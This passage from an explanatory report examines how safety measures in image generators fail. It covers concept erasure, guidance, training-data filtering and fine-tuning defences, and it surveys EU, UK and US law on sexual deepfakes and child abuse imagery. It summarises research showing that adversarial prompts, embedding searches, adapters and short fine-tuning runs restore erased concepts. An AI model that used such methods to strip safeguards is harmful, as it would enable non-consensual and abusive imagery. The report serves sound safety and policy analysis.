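AdvUnlearn's 72.5% seems to contradict its poor scores in the tests by Alam and colleagues. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced the method as a defence against adversarial prompts, so neither result follows from its intended purpose.

One possible explanation is that the erasure and the further training changed different parts of the model. AdvUnlearn usually edits the text encoder, while Li, Liu and colleagues trained only additions to the denoiser. The denoiser still received altered information about the style from the edited encoder, so the training had to work around the erasure and couldn't undo it directly. If so, the result is little evidence of what would happen if someone also trained the encoder or replaced it with an unedited copy.

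This explanation is incomplete, because Alam and colleagues also trained only the cross-attention layers, and AdvUnlearn still scored just 0.120. The two studies differ in both the erased content and the training, and one covers only a single painter. The 72.5% result is an exception to the pattern, but it isn't strong enough evidence to recommend AdvUnlearn for a released model.

### How far one painter generalises

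The comparison covers one style on a model from 2022. Van Gogh is probably among the easier concepts to restore, because his style is distinctive and the base model drew it readily. Nudity or a particular person's face might return faster or slower, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The classifier's standard was also lenient. It counted the style as present whenever Van Gogh was among its ten most likely artists, so an erasure rate of 0% doesn't mean that every picture was a convincing imitation. The researchers didn't compare the erased models with one that had never learned the style, so it is hard to tell how much of the style further training recovered and how much it taught afresh. That distinction matters for understanding what erasure does, but hardly at all to an artist whose style the model can produce again.

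Newer architectures may behave differently. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) warns that techniques developed to relearn a concept in one model family may not transfer to another, which is a reason not to apply these percentages to a current transformer. The warning offers little reassurance about safety, because it concerns particular techniques and a determined person can look for others.

### Erasure that anticipates further training

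Some developers have tried to build erasure that survives fine-tuning. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, suspect that earlier methods fail because they make a model safe only at its current weights. A few steps of harmless training can move the model to nearby weights where it is unsafe again. Their method, ResAlign, tries to make the model safe at all of those nearby weights too.

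With θ for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run, ResAlign minimises

H(θ) + a · R(θ) + b · [H(θ′) − H(θ)]

H is a harm term that falls as the model gets worse at denoising inappropriate pictures. R measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have drifted from those of the base model, and a and b set the balance. The last part is new and penalises any harmful ability that fine-tuning would bring back. When b is 1, the two H(θ) terms cancel, and only the harm left after fine-tuning counts.

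The developer can't know how other people will fine-tune the model, so ResAlign simulates a variety of datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings. It then has to work out how to change the starting weights so that the fine-tuned ones end up safer. Tracing this back through every step of every simulated run would take too much memory. Li, Gu and colleagues use a shortcut, in which θ′ is the point that minimises

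fine-tuning loss + ½ · ‖θ′ − θ‖²

The second term keeps the fine-tuned weights close to where they started, which suits the short runs people usually use for personalisation. In the two-dimensional example, the term adds 1 to each curvature, so the movement along the erased direction shrinks from 2.0 to 0.1 / 1.05, or about 0.095. The shortcut therefore leaves out most of the slow drift that made long training dangerous in that example, so a long fine-tuning run is an obvious test for ResAlign.

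Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign retained its safety better than earlier erasure methods across a wide range of datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings. They also report that it remained effective when some of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and against attacks adapted to the defence. But outperforming the earlier methods is easy because, by the paper's own account, models treated with those methods can become nearly as harmful as the original model after training on harmless data alone. The eleven methods that Alam and colleagues ranked don't include ResAlign, so their results provide no independent check.

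An earlier defence, *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* by Pan, Gao and colleagues, was inspired by the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. Li, Gu and colleagues compared it with their own method and found that it improved only slightly on ordinary erasure and noticeably harmed the model's other pictures. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) and *GIFT* (2025) also aim to keep concepts from returning through training, and *GIFT* specifically targets malicious fine-tuning.

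A later paper, *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025), shows that further training can reverse the leading erasure methods that work by fine-tuning the model. It then proposes a defence based on memorisation and reports better robustness. But it tests that defence against its own attack, and resisting one known attack falls well short of showing that erasure is "irreversible", as the title puts it.

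Research on language models gives a reason to be sceptical of claims that an erasure survives further training until outsiders have tested them. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, subjected 21 open-weight language models to nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the most damaging version of each that left the model's general ability largely intact. Every model's worst score for harmful answers exceeded 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, including five models with added defences. They also cite a review which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when outsiders test them. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* reports that unrelated training can quickly restore unlearned information in language models by accident.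 In Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, two defences built to resist fine-tuning failed against attacks that involved no fine-tuning. These figures don't carry over to image generators, because most of these language-model defences train a model to refuse requests, while erasure tries to remove the ability to draw something. But a developer who claims that an erasure survives further training should still let outsiders choose the training, and should also test the erasure against attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

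## Does combining guidance, erasure and filtered training data help?

Guidance and erasure can interfere with each other, so guidance may not catch what erasure misses. Guidance works by subtracting the model's own prediction for the unwanted concept, and erasure changes that prediction.

### Steering away from a concept the model no longer recognises

The earlier ESD example shows how this can go wrong. For one number in the latents, the unprompted prediction is 0, and the base model predicts 0.50 for "nudity". Given an unusual prompt that gets past the erasure, the erased model predicts 0.40. At a guidance scale of 7.5, that prompt produces a guided prediction of 3.0 without a negative prompt. The table shows what happens if the loop also uses "nudity" as a negative prompt.

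| | Prediction for "nudity" | Result with the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 + 7.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −0.25 |
| Erasure that treats the name as an empty prompt | 0 | 0 + 7.5 × (0.40 − 0) = 3.0 |
| ESD | −0.50 | −0.50 + 7.5 × (0.40 + 0.50) = 6.25 |

The negative prompt works on the base model and has no effect in the second row. With ESD, it pushes the picture back toward nudity, because it subtracts a prediction for "nudity" that already points away from nudity. SLD would leave the value at 3.0 in both erased models, since the differences (0.40 and 0.90) are above its threshold. Real erased models don't follow this pattern as neatly.

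In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) combined guidance with DUO, an erasure method that trains a model on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. They used DUO to erase nudity or violence from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at four strengths, then added either SLD's medium setting or SAFREE, which moves the prompt's embedding away from a list of unwanted terms. They argue that an erased model has learned to ignore such terms, so guidance that relies on them has little effect.

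Their remedy replaces the written terms with an embedding that still represents the concept in the erased model. They find this embedding with concept inversion, which is normally an attack, and the guidance then steers away from it. The table shows the share of pictures that a classifier judged safe. Other researchers wrote the 95 nudity prompts to defeat safeguards, and the 150 violence prompts are among the worst in I2P.

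| | Erasure alone | With SLD, written terms | With SLD, found embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, weakest erasure | 44% | 48% | 94% |
| Nudity, second | 72% | 72% | 99% |
| Nudity, third | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| Nudity, strongest | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Violence, weakest erasure | 19% | 58% | 76% |
| Violence, second | 61% | 76% | 88% |
| Violence, third | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Violence, strongest | 61% | 56% | 62% |

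Ordinary SLD tripled the share of safe pictures for violence at the weakest erasure, so "ineffective" is too strong a word for these results. Shin and colleagues call the gains on violence marginal because they also consider how closely the pictures resemble the base model's. By that standard, the second-weakest erasure without guidance does about as well as the weakest with SLD (61% safe against 58%, with nearly the same resemblance). For nudity, the stronger erasure was clearly better than adding SLD (72% safe against 48%). Adding SAFREE with written terms reduced the share of safe pictures for nudity at the two middle erasure strengths, from 72% to 68% and from 93% to 84%.

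The tables don't include SLD or SAFREE on the unerased model, so they can't show how much of the weakness comes from the erasure. SLD's medium setting also did badly against some attack prompts in tests by Kil and colleagues, which involved no erasure. The found embedding is better evidence for the diagnosis, because changing only the negative input raised the share from 48% to 94%, but the embedding might also have improved guidance on the base model.

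The remedy has drawbacks. Resemblance to the base model's pictures fell in every case, for example from 0.64 to 0.42 for violence at the third strength with SLD. The provider needs a set of harmful pictures to run the search, although an embedding found at one strength worked well at the other three. The embedding also made the original Stable Diffusion produce a harmful picture, so a provider would have to keep the embedding private, which is possible in a hosted service but not if it ships with a released model.

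### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its filtered training set

Data filtering removes pictures of a concept before training so that the model doesn't learn it. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers removed sexual pictures from the training data but used a text encoder whose own training data had not been filtered in the same way.

Schramowski and colleagues compared this model with version 1.4, with and without SLD. The table gives the share of inappropriate pictures. For the last row, they used their prompts that combine a country's name with the word "body" and counted only nudity.

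| | SD 1.4 | SD 1.4 with SLD | SD 2.0 | SD 2.0 with SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual prompts | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| I2P, all prompts | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Country prompts | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

They conclude that filtering and guidance together work best. The benefit is clear for the country prompts. For sexual prompts, the combination beats guidance alone by one point, well within the classifiers' errors. Over all of I2P, it does no better than guidance alone, which is unsurprising because the filter covered only sexual content. The two versions also have different text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

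Filtering the training data reduced nudity less than erasure did in the ESD paper. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD cut the number of pictures with nudity on the I2P prompts from 796 to 134, while the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 still made 417. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) counted 376 detections for version 1.4 and 197 for version 2.1, whose makers filtered its training data less aggressively than 2.0's. The filtered model therefore had about 48% fewer detections in both studies. In the second study, two early erasers did worse than the filtered model, with 221 and 334 detections, so whether erasure works better than filtering depends on the eraser.

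### Should a model learn what it is meant to avoid?

Schramowski and colleagues worry that removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data would weaken guidance. An overlapping group, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), makes a fuller case against relying on filtering in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*. They argue that ideas of what is inappropriate differ between people and change over time. Changing a filter's definition means retraining the model, while editing a guidance text takes seconds.

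They tested 11 models with a negative prompt and with SEGA, a guidance method related to SLD. On sexual prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures was:

| | No guidance | Negative prompt | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, unfiltered | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| SD 2.0, filtered | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| SD 2.1, filtered less strictly | 22% | 5% | 3% |

These results support the claim that guidance does more than this kind of filtering. SEGA removed 83% of the inappropriate pictures from versions 1.4 and 2.0 and 86% from version 2.1, so the results don't suggest that filtering weakens guidance. The filters were incomplete, though, and a model trained without any nudity might respond differently.

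Much of the knowledge that guidance needs may also be in the text encoder, which filtering the training pictures doesn't change. Brack and colleagues got their best result, 1% with SEGA, from MultiFusion, which has the same image-generating part as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but a more capable text encoder. If guidance depends mainly on the encoder, a developer could filter the pictures and still use guidance.

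The argument for filtering training data is that users can't switch it off. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about open weights and calls measures taken during training "the more durable ones". Schramowski is a co-author, so at least one of SLD's developers now sees more value in filtering than the 2023 SLD paper suggested.

### What a controlled test of filtering found

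Friedrich and colleagues trained the same transformer model several times, changing only the training images. A safety classifier had flagged 1.2% of the roughly eight million images as unsafe. The researchers removed all of these for one version and raised the unsafe share to as much as 9.6% for others. They generated 10,000 images with each model, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from unsafe ones.

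With no flagged pictures in the training data, 16.6% of output was unsafe, compared with 20.6% at the original level of flagged pictures and 26.4% at the highest. For safe prompts, the unsafe share stayed at about 1% whatever the training data. Filtering caused no measurable loss of quality. It affected nudity and sexual content most, and hardly affected hate and self-harm.

The filtered model's 16.6% is high for a model trained on supposedly safe pictures. A stricter filter, which dropped every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, reduced it only to 13.6%. A model trained on filtered real photographs, instead of the AI-generated pictures used for the other models, reached 23.1%. The researchers conclude that the model can compose unsafe scenes from individually safe parts. This is plausible, especially as their categories include weapons and disasters, which a model could assemble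 from ordinary pictures.

They also combined filtering with SafeCLIP, a version of the CLIP text encoder trained to ignore unsafe meanings. The table shows the share of output that was unsafe.

| | Original training data | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP encoder | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP encoder | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Filtering and SafeCLIP together remove 8.9 points, close to the 9.3 obtained by adding their separate effects (3.8 for filtering and 5.5 for SafeCLIP). Neither depends on the model recognising the unwanted concept, whereas DUO and written guidance do.

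Further training then undid much of the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had judged safe. The filtered model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, above the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning. The filtered SafeCLIP model's rate rose by a similar 9.4 points. Filtered models were still safer than unfiltered ones that had the same fine-tuning, but the gap was smaller than before. Since the new pictures contained nothing unsafe, fine-tuning may have raised the rates by making the models better at drawing in general.

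Developers appear to filter for nudity more than for anything else. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts on 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and unsafe output rose by about six points a year while nudity stayed flat. The reason is hard to confirm because, as Ziv and Sharif note, model makers usually disclose little about their training data.

### When a model combines permitted concepts

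A filter can remove every example of a forbidden kind of picture but leave in pictures of the separate concepts it combines. This matters most for child sexual abuse material. A model trained on both pictures of children and adult sexual content may be able to combine the two, so child-safety groups recommend keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

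Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this kind of filter with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They first compared more than 20 ways to detect pictures of children. The best detector found 93.9% of them on one dataset but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. On a larger dataset it found 87.3%, which left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children among 34 million. Even a 93.9% detection rate would leave millions of pictures of children in a training set of commercial scale.

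The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, and asked people to judge the results. They measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed to get the stand-in picture with 95% probability. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, which corresponds to r of about 22%. Filtering made each attempt less likely to succeed, and the people in the resulting pictures looked older, but it would make little difference to someone willing to try a dozen times. After fine-tuning on pictures of the missing concept, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered models.

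To test a perfect filter, they used a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model can't have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After fine-tuning on pictures of it, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. This fits the control experiments by Pham and colleagues, in which searches for embeddings with frozen weights did much worse on concepts the model had never learned. A complete filter can withstand prompts and probably most such searches, but it can't stop someone from fine-tuning the model on the concept later.

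Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for pictures of children give "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". The closed-weight conclusion may be too pessimistic for a hosted service that also limits attempts or checks its output, which the study didn't test. The researchers acknowledge that the stand-in they used to reach the open-weight conclusion is simpler than the real material, but they expect larger models to relearn a concept more easily. They propose that an open-weight defence should make restoring the concept take about as much effort as training a model from scratch, and the filter fell far short of that standard.

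Removing a broader concept, such as all people instead of only children, would be safer but would limit what the model can draw more severely. An earlier team removed all people from a training set, and its model then couldn't draw people at all. Filtering out only children has smaller side effects. On one dataset, for example, the filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds.

Developers can't list every dangerous combination in advance. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) trained detectors on pairs of harmless concepts that become harmful together. The detectors improved on familiar pairs but did worse on new ones. A new meme can also make a previously innocent pair offensive.

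### Which combinations researchers have tested, and against whom

| | Everyday or risky prompts | Prompts written to defeat safeguards | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure (DUO) and guidance | Violence | Nudity | Not tested |
| Filtering (SD 2.0 and 2.1) and guidance | All I2P categories | Not tested | Not tested |
| Filtering and SafeCLIP | Nine unsafe categories | Partly, in the same prompt set | Harmless pictures only |

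Most of the evidence is in the second and third columns, which describe what a hosted user can do. (Friedrich and colleagues call all their unsafe prompts adversarial, but many came from sites where people share ordinary requests.) Someone who holds the weights can turn off the guidance in the first two combinations, leaving only DUO or the filter.

Filtering the training data and then erasing what the model still learned about a concept would not rely on guidance, which users can turn off. Erasure might also work better on a model that learned less about the concept. None of these studies tested that combination, either against prompts or against further training.

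## What does the law require of those who release or host image generators?

A company can now break EU law by supplying an image generator without adequate safeguards, even if it never meant the generator to produce illegal pictures. The rule comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act of 2024. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, and its two bans on sexual imagery have applied since 2 December. British and American laws on such imagery mostly target other people, such as those who build tools for abuse or publish the pictures.

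### What the EU bans

The first ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, whether or not the child is identifiable. Both bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but the conditions differ for providers and deployers.

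A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name, even free of charge. A provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to produce the banned material.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

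Capability alone is therefore not enough. Recital 12, part of the regulation's preamble, adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. Recitals aren't binding on their own, as the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

A deployer, meaning someone who uses a system professionally, breaks the ban only by using the system for a banned purpose. An advertising agency that makes product photographs with a poorly protected generator doesn't break it, and neither does one that produces a banned picture by accident. Private users mostly fall outside the ban, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would normally be liable under criminal law instead. Entrevue's *Sexual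 Deepfakes* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the ban as covering any deliberate use of AI for these purposes.

The bans also cover much less than the nudity that researchers measure. Recital 12 leaves out adult nudes that show no identifiable person, cartoonish depictions, and pictures made with the subject's explicit consent, so a model can score badly on I2P and still be lawful. A good score doesn't show that a system complies, either, because I2P doesn't test whether the system will undress a real person in an uploaded photograph, as "nudification" apps do.

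Consent is a particular problem for weight-based safety because concept erasure can't separate pictures made with the subject's consent from those made without it. Under recital 12, the provider of a system intended for intimate pictures of real people should distribute it in a way that lets someone reliably collect and demonstrate consent. An unrestricted public download seems unable to do that.

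### How robust a safeguard must be

Article 5 of the regulation requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the regulation does not set a maximum failure rate, specify a test set or approve a technique. Recital 12 treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material, or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood in each specific case. The recital's standard sounds easier to meet, but only the article is binding, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the recital.

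Under the recital, providers must also consider known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including ways to bypass the safeguard that need no significant technical modification. The research on evasion is therefore probably legally relevant. For years, researchers have published prompts that defeat safeguards, so a provider who tests only ordinary prompts would struggle to argue that these attacks were unforeseeable. Passing a published benchmark wouldn't necessarily be enough, since neither the article nor the recital mentions one.

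Recital 12 lists possible measures, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. It doesn't mention concept erasure or safety guidance by name, but the list isn't exhaustive. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers of image models to revisit several of the listed measures, but this advice doesn't amount to a claim that any of them satisfies the law.

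The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices don't cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The final version won't settle every dispute. The Commission describes its existing guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

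### What counts as a significant technical modification?

For released models, much depends on this phrase, which the regulation doesn't define. It could refer to the skill and work involved, or to how much the system changes. The table applies both readings to the previously described ways of losing a safeguard. The last column is an unofficial interpretation of the wording.

| How the safeguard fails | What changes | Significant technical modification? |
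|---|---|---|
| Someone types an unusual prompt | Nothing in the system | Almost certainly not |
| Someone sets the safety scale to zero | One setting | Probably not |
| Someone searches for an embedding | Only the input, though the search takes skill and computing power | Unclear |
| Someone loads a ready-made adapter | One added file, which another person trained | Unclear |
| Someone trains the model on the erased concept | The weights | More likely, but the training may be short |

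The choice of reading matters for adapters, which take little effort to load but can change the model's behaviour as much as retraining does. If courts look at the user's effort, the provider may have to guard against adapters already in circulation, but it has a better defence if they look at the change to the model.

Training on the erased concept isn't a clear case either, because a short run can undo an erasure completely, as Li, Liu and colleagues found. A provider would probably call any retraining significant because it alters the weights. A regulator could answer that a short run is foreseeable misuse that the safeguard should withstand.

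Safety guidance in a released model looks weaker under either reading, because a user can disable it with a documented setting. If the model readily produces the banned material with that setting off, the provider would struggle to present the guidance as a reliable safeguard. But no court has decided this, and the regulation doesn't rule guidance out.

### Who is responsible after someone removes a safeguard?

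When someone else removes a safeguard, the original provider's liability depends on whether the provider could have foreseen the removal, how much modification the removal took, and whether the safeguards were adequate at release.

The provider may also have to respond when people observe or report a circumvention. Recital 12 calls for corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". For a provider who keeps control through a platform or web interface, these could include tracking and reporting misuse. The developer of a released model can publish a corrected version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The regulation doesn't specify what else that developer should do.

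An open-source licence doesn't remove these duties, because the AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its requirements but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. It is less clear whether the bans cover every released model, since they apply to AI *systems*, and the Act's recitals treat a model as a component that needs others, such as a user interface, to become a system. A download with weights, a sampling loop and a ready-made interface would fit that description fairly well, but a file of weights alone might not. Recital 12's reference to open-source releases suggests that lawmakers expected the bans to apply to some of them, but it doesn't show which ones.

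In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They wrote in October 2026, before the ban applied. Their recommendation suggests that they weren't confident the ban covered such misuse, but it doesn't prove that the law leaves it out.

The person who removes the safeguard has separate responsibilities. A deployer who removes it to produce the banned material breaks the ban on use, and recital 12 expressly mentions this case. Someone who republishes the altered system under their own name could become its provider, and would break the ban if producing the material is the system's intended purpose. However, the AI Act defines making a system available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who shares a file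 for free may fall outside the ban. If the file is only an adapter, it may not count as a system.

Two other rules determine when a modifier takes over a provider's duties, but neither fits this situation well. One is Article 25 of the AI Act, which makes some modifiers the new provider. Under the amended text, the first provider then stops being the provider of that system. But the article's triggers concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an image generator normally isn't one.

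The other rule concerns general-purpose AI models, which can include large text-to-image models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally becomes the provider of such a model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Restoring an erased concept takes a tiny fraction of that. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which may indicate a newer edition or an error in the year. The threshold allocates duties such as documentation, and falling below it doesn't exempt anyone from the bans.

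### Sites that host other people's models

Hosting a model and running it for users may carry different duties. The AI Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time someone makes a system available in the EU. A site that only stores a model already released in the EU by its developer doesn't clearly place it on the market, put it into service or use it. A site that also runs the model for visitors looks much more like a provider or deployer of a system. This is a reading of the definitions, and the final guidelines may differ.

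The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also requires sites that store other people's files to deal with illegal content once they know about it. The Brussels Times reports that on the first day of the new bans, the Commission used this law to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading. Those requests did not cover sites that host model weights.

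Shultz and colleagues criticise the Digital Services Act for setting no fixed deadline for removing the pictures and for placing its strongest duties only on the largest platforms. They propose new duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. The bans impose no such duties.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and people can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of image generators have a separate duty to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format, but marking a picture doesn't make it lawful under the bans. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a grace period for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 ended on the day the bans took effect, and that breaches of this duty can bring fines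 of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### Abuse tools and authorised testing in the United Kingdom

The UK's rule for image generators is narrower and depends on what the tool is for. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence covers a general-purpose generator that someone has adapted for this purpose, but not one that merely has a weak safeguard. The definition includes information in electronic form, so it could plausibly cover an adapter file.

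Testing a safeguard against this material is legally risky, because the test may create an illegal image if the safeguard fails. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to carry out such tests. Researchers without permission have to use substitutes, like the child wearing glasses in the study by Creţu and colleagues. In the EU, Recital 13 mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as a legitimate activity, but the exception in the regulation applies only where a member state's law provides a defence.

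The wording and starting dates of the British measures may have changed since those 2025 versions. Shultz and colleagues say the UK has newly enacted a rule requiring the removal of non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. The government had proposed that rule as an amendment to the same bill, which suggests that the bill has become law but doesn't show which parts are in force. The 48-hour rule applies to the images, so it doesn't make developers build stronger safeguards.

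### Publication and takedown in the United States

The main federal law in the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, also focuses on what happens after someone has made an image. It criminalizes knowingly publishing, or threatening to publish, non-consensual intimate images, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms built around users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal requirement.

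The Act doesn't require a developer to put any safeguard in an image generator before releasing it. A model-hosting site that also displays users' pictures might have to take down an image, but the takedown duty doesn't cover the model that produced it. Federal laws on child sexual abuse material are separate and can apply to AI-generated images.

Some states go further and target companies that supply services to deepfake pornography sites. In October 2025 California passed AB 621, which extends civil liability to those who knowingly help to create or disclose sexually explicit deepfakes without the subject's consent. A company that keeps serving such a site after receiving evidence of what the site does risks being presumed to have known. A payment processor or web host can therefore be liable without having built or run a generator. The law doesn't set a technical standard for the safeguards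 in a released model.

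## Which safeguard is defensible when the weights are released?

A developer who plans to publish an image generator's weights can ship it with adjustable safety guidance, erase unwanted content from the weights, change the training data so the model never learns it, or withhold the weights. Each option has serious defenders, who seem to disagree about which technique works but also want different things from a safeguard.

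### Four positions

One argument for adjustable guidance, made by Schramowski and colleagues, is that people differ in what they find inappropriate. Guidance is also hard to oversell, because a developer who ships it as a documented setting with a list of what it suppresses isn't claiming that the model can't produce those things. However, safety guidance fits some current models poorly. Black Forest Labs states in its model card *FLUX.2-dev* that it trained the model with guidance distillation. This builds prompt guidance into the model's own predictions, so generation no longer includes the subtraction that safety guidance reuses.

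The best argument for erasure is that it works by default. On Hugging Face, FLUX.2-dev had about 321,000 downloads in a month, while the site listed only 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions of it. People also adapt models privately, but with a gap this large, most users probably run the model as released. Erasure protects those users without any effort on their part, and it stays in place when a downstream developer writes a new sampling loop. Later tests contradicted the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that people with the weights can't circumvent erasure, but this argument doesn't depend on that claim.

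Chinmay Hegde, a co-author of the concept-inversion study by Pham and colleagues, told NYU Tandon, where he teaches, that making generators incapable of producing bad content requires "altering the model training itself, rather than relying on post hoc fixes". He added that once a model has reliably learned a concept, it is virtually impossible to remove it completely. On their project page, Pham and colleagues question whether erasure should count as an AI safety method.

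The evidence from frozen weights supports Hegde, since searches for embeddings did much worse on concepts that a model had never learned. But "incapable" is a very high standard, and changing the training data doesn't meet it either. Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can teach a model a concept it has never seen. Hegde's argument is a good reason to prefer filtering to erasure as a defense against unusual inputs, but it doesn't show that a filtered model is safe to release.

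The argument for withholding the weights is that the provider can still fix a safeguard that fails. Even Black Forest Labs, which publishes its models, concedes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it can't fully withdraw a model if someone discovers a vulnerability after release. The main drawback is that outsiders can't study or build on the model. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* defends open models because they let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". Pham, Lu, Suriyakumar and their colleagues, for example, could test concept erasure only because anyone can download Stable Diffusion 1.4.

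### What a release safeguard can achieve

A safeguard on a released model can protect ordinary users from pictures they didn't ask for, like the nudity that Stable Diffusion produced for the country prompts. It can also make it harder for someone determined to get such pictures. The most ambitious aim is denial, meaning that nobody can get the pictures from the model, whatever they do to it.

| | Protection of ordinary users after accidental changes | Cost of deliberate removal | Denial |
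|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Lasts until someone's sampling loop omits it | Changing one setting | No |
| Erasure | Survives a new loop, but harmless training can weaken it | A search for an input, or a short training run | No |
| Filtered training data | Survives a new loop and keeps part of its benefit after harmless training | A training run on pictures of the concept | Only while nobody trains the model, and only if the filter is complete |

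If ordinary users will run the model exactly as the developer packaged it, guidance can work as well as erasure and do less damage to other images, as SLD did compared with ESD in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. Changing the weights or the training data is a better choice if other developers will adapt the model before it reaches those users.

Erasure methods differ greatly in how well they survive fine-tuning. A stable method may have removed little to begin with, as UCE did with unsafe content. A developer should therefore compare methods by how much unwanted content the model still produces after fine-tuning.

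Guidance does almost nothing to hinder someone who deliberately removes it. Erasure and filtering are somewhat harder to undo, since the person needs skill, computing power and usually example pictures. In tests by Creţu and colleagues, filtering made almost no difference once someone had fine-tuned the model on the missing concept, although it should be harder to undo than erasure because the model has to learn the concept instead of recovering it.

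### How many people have to do the work

Making a safeguard harder to remove protects fewer people if one person can remove it and share the resulting model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that one large sharing site had 34,439 publicly downloadable models that users had adapted to depict real people. These models were downloaded about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The study also examined 2,083 such models from two sites in more detail. Of these, 96% depicted women, and the study found no suggestion that the women had consented.

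Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 models, about 80% of which were LoRA adapters. One account had uploaded 975 models. Downloads averaged about 5,300 per uploading account. A safeguard that stops most people but not the few thousand most skilled would therefore do little to reduce the supply of models depicting celebrities.

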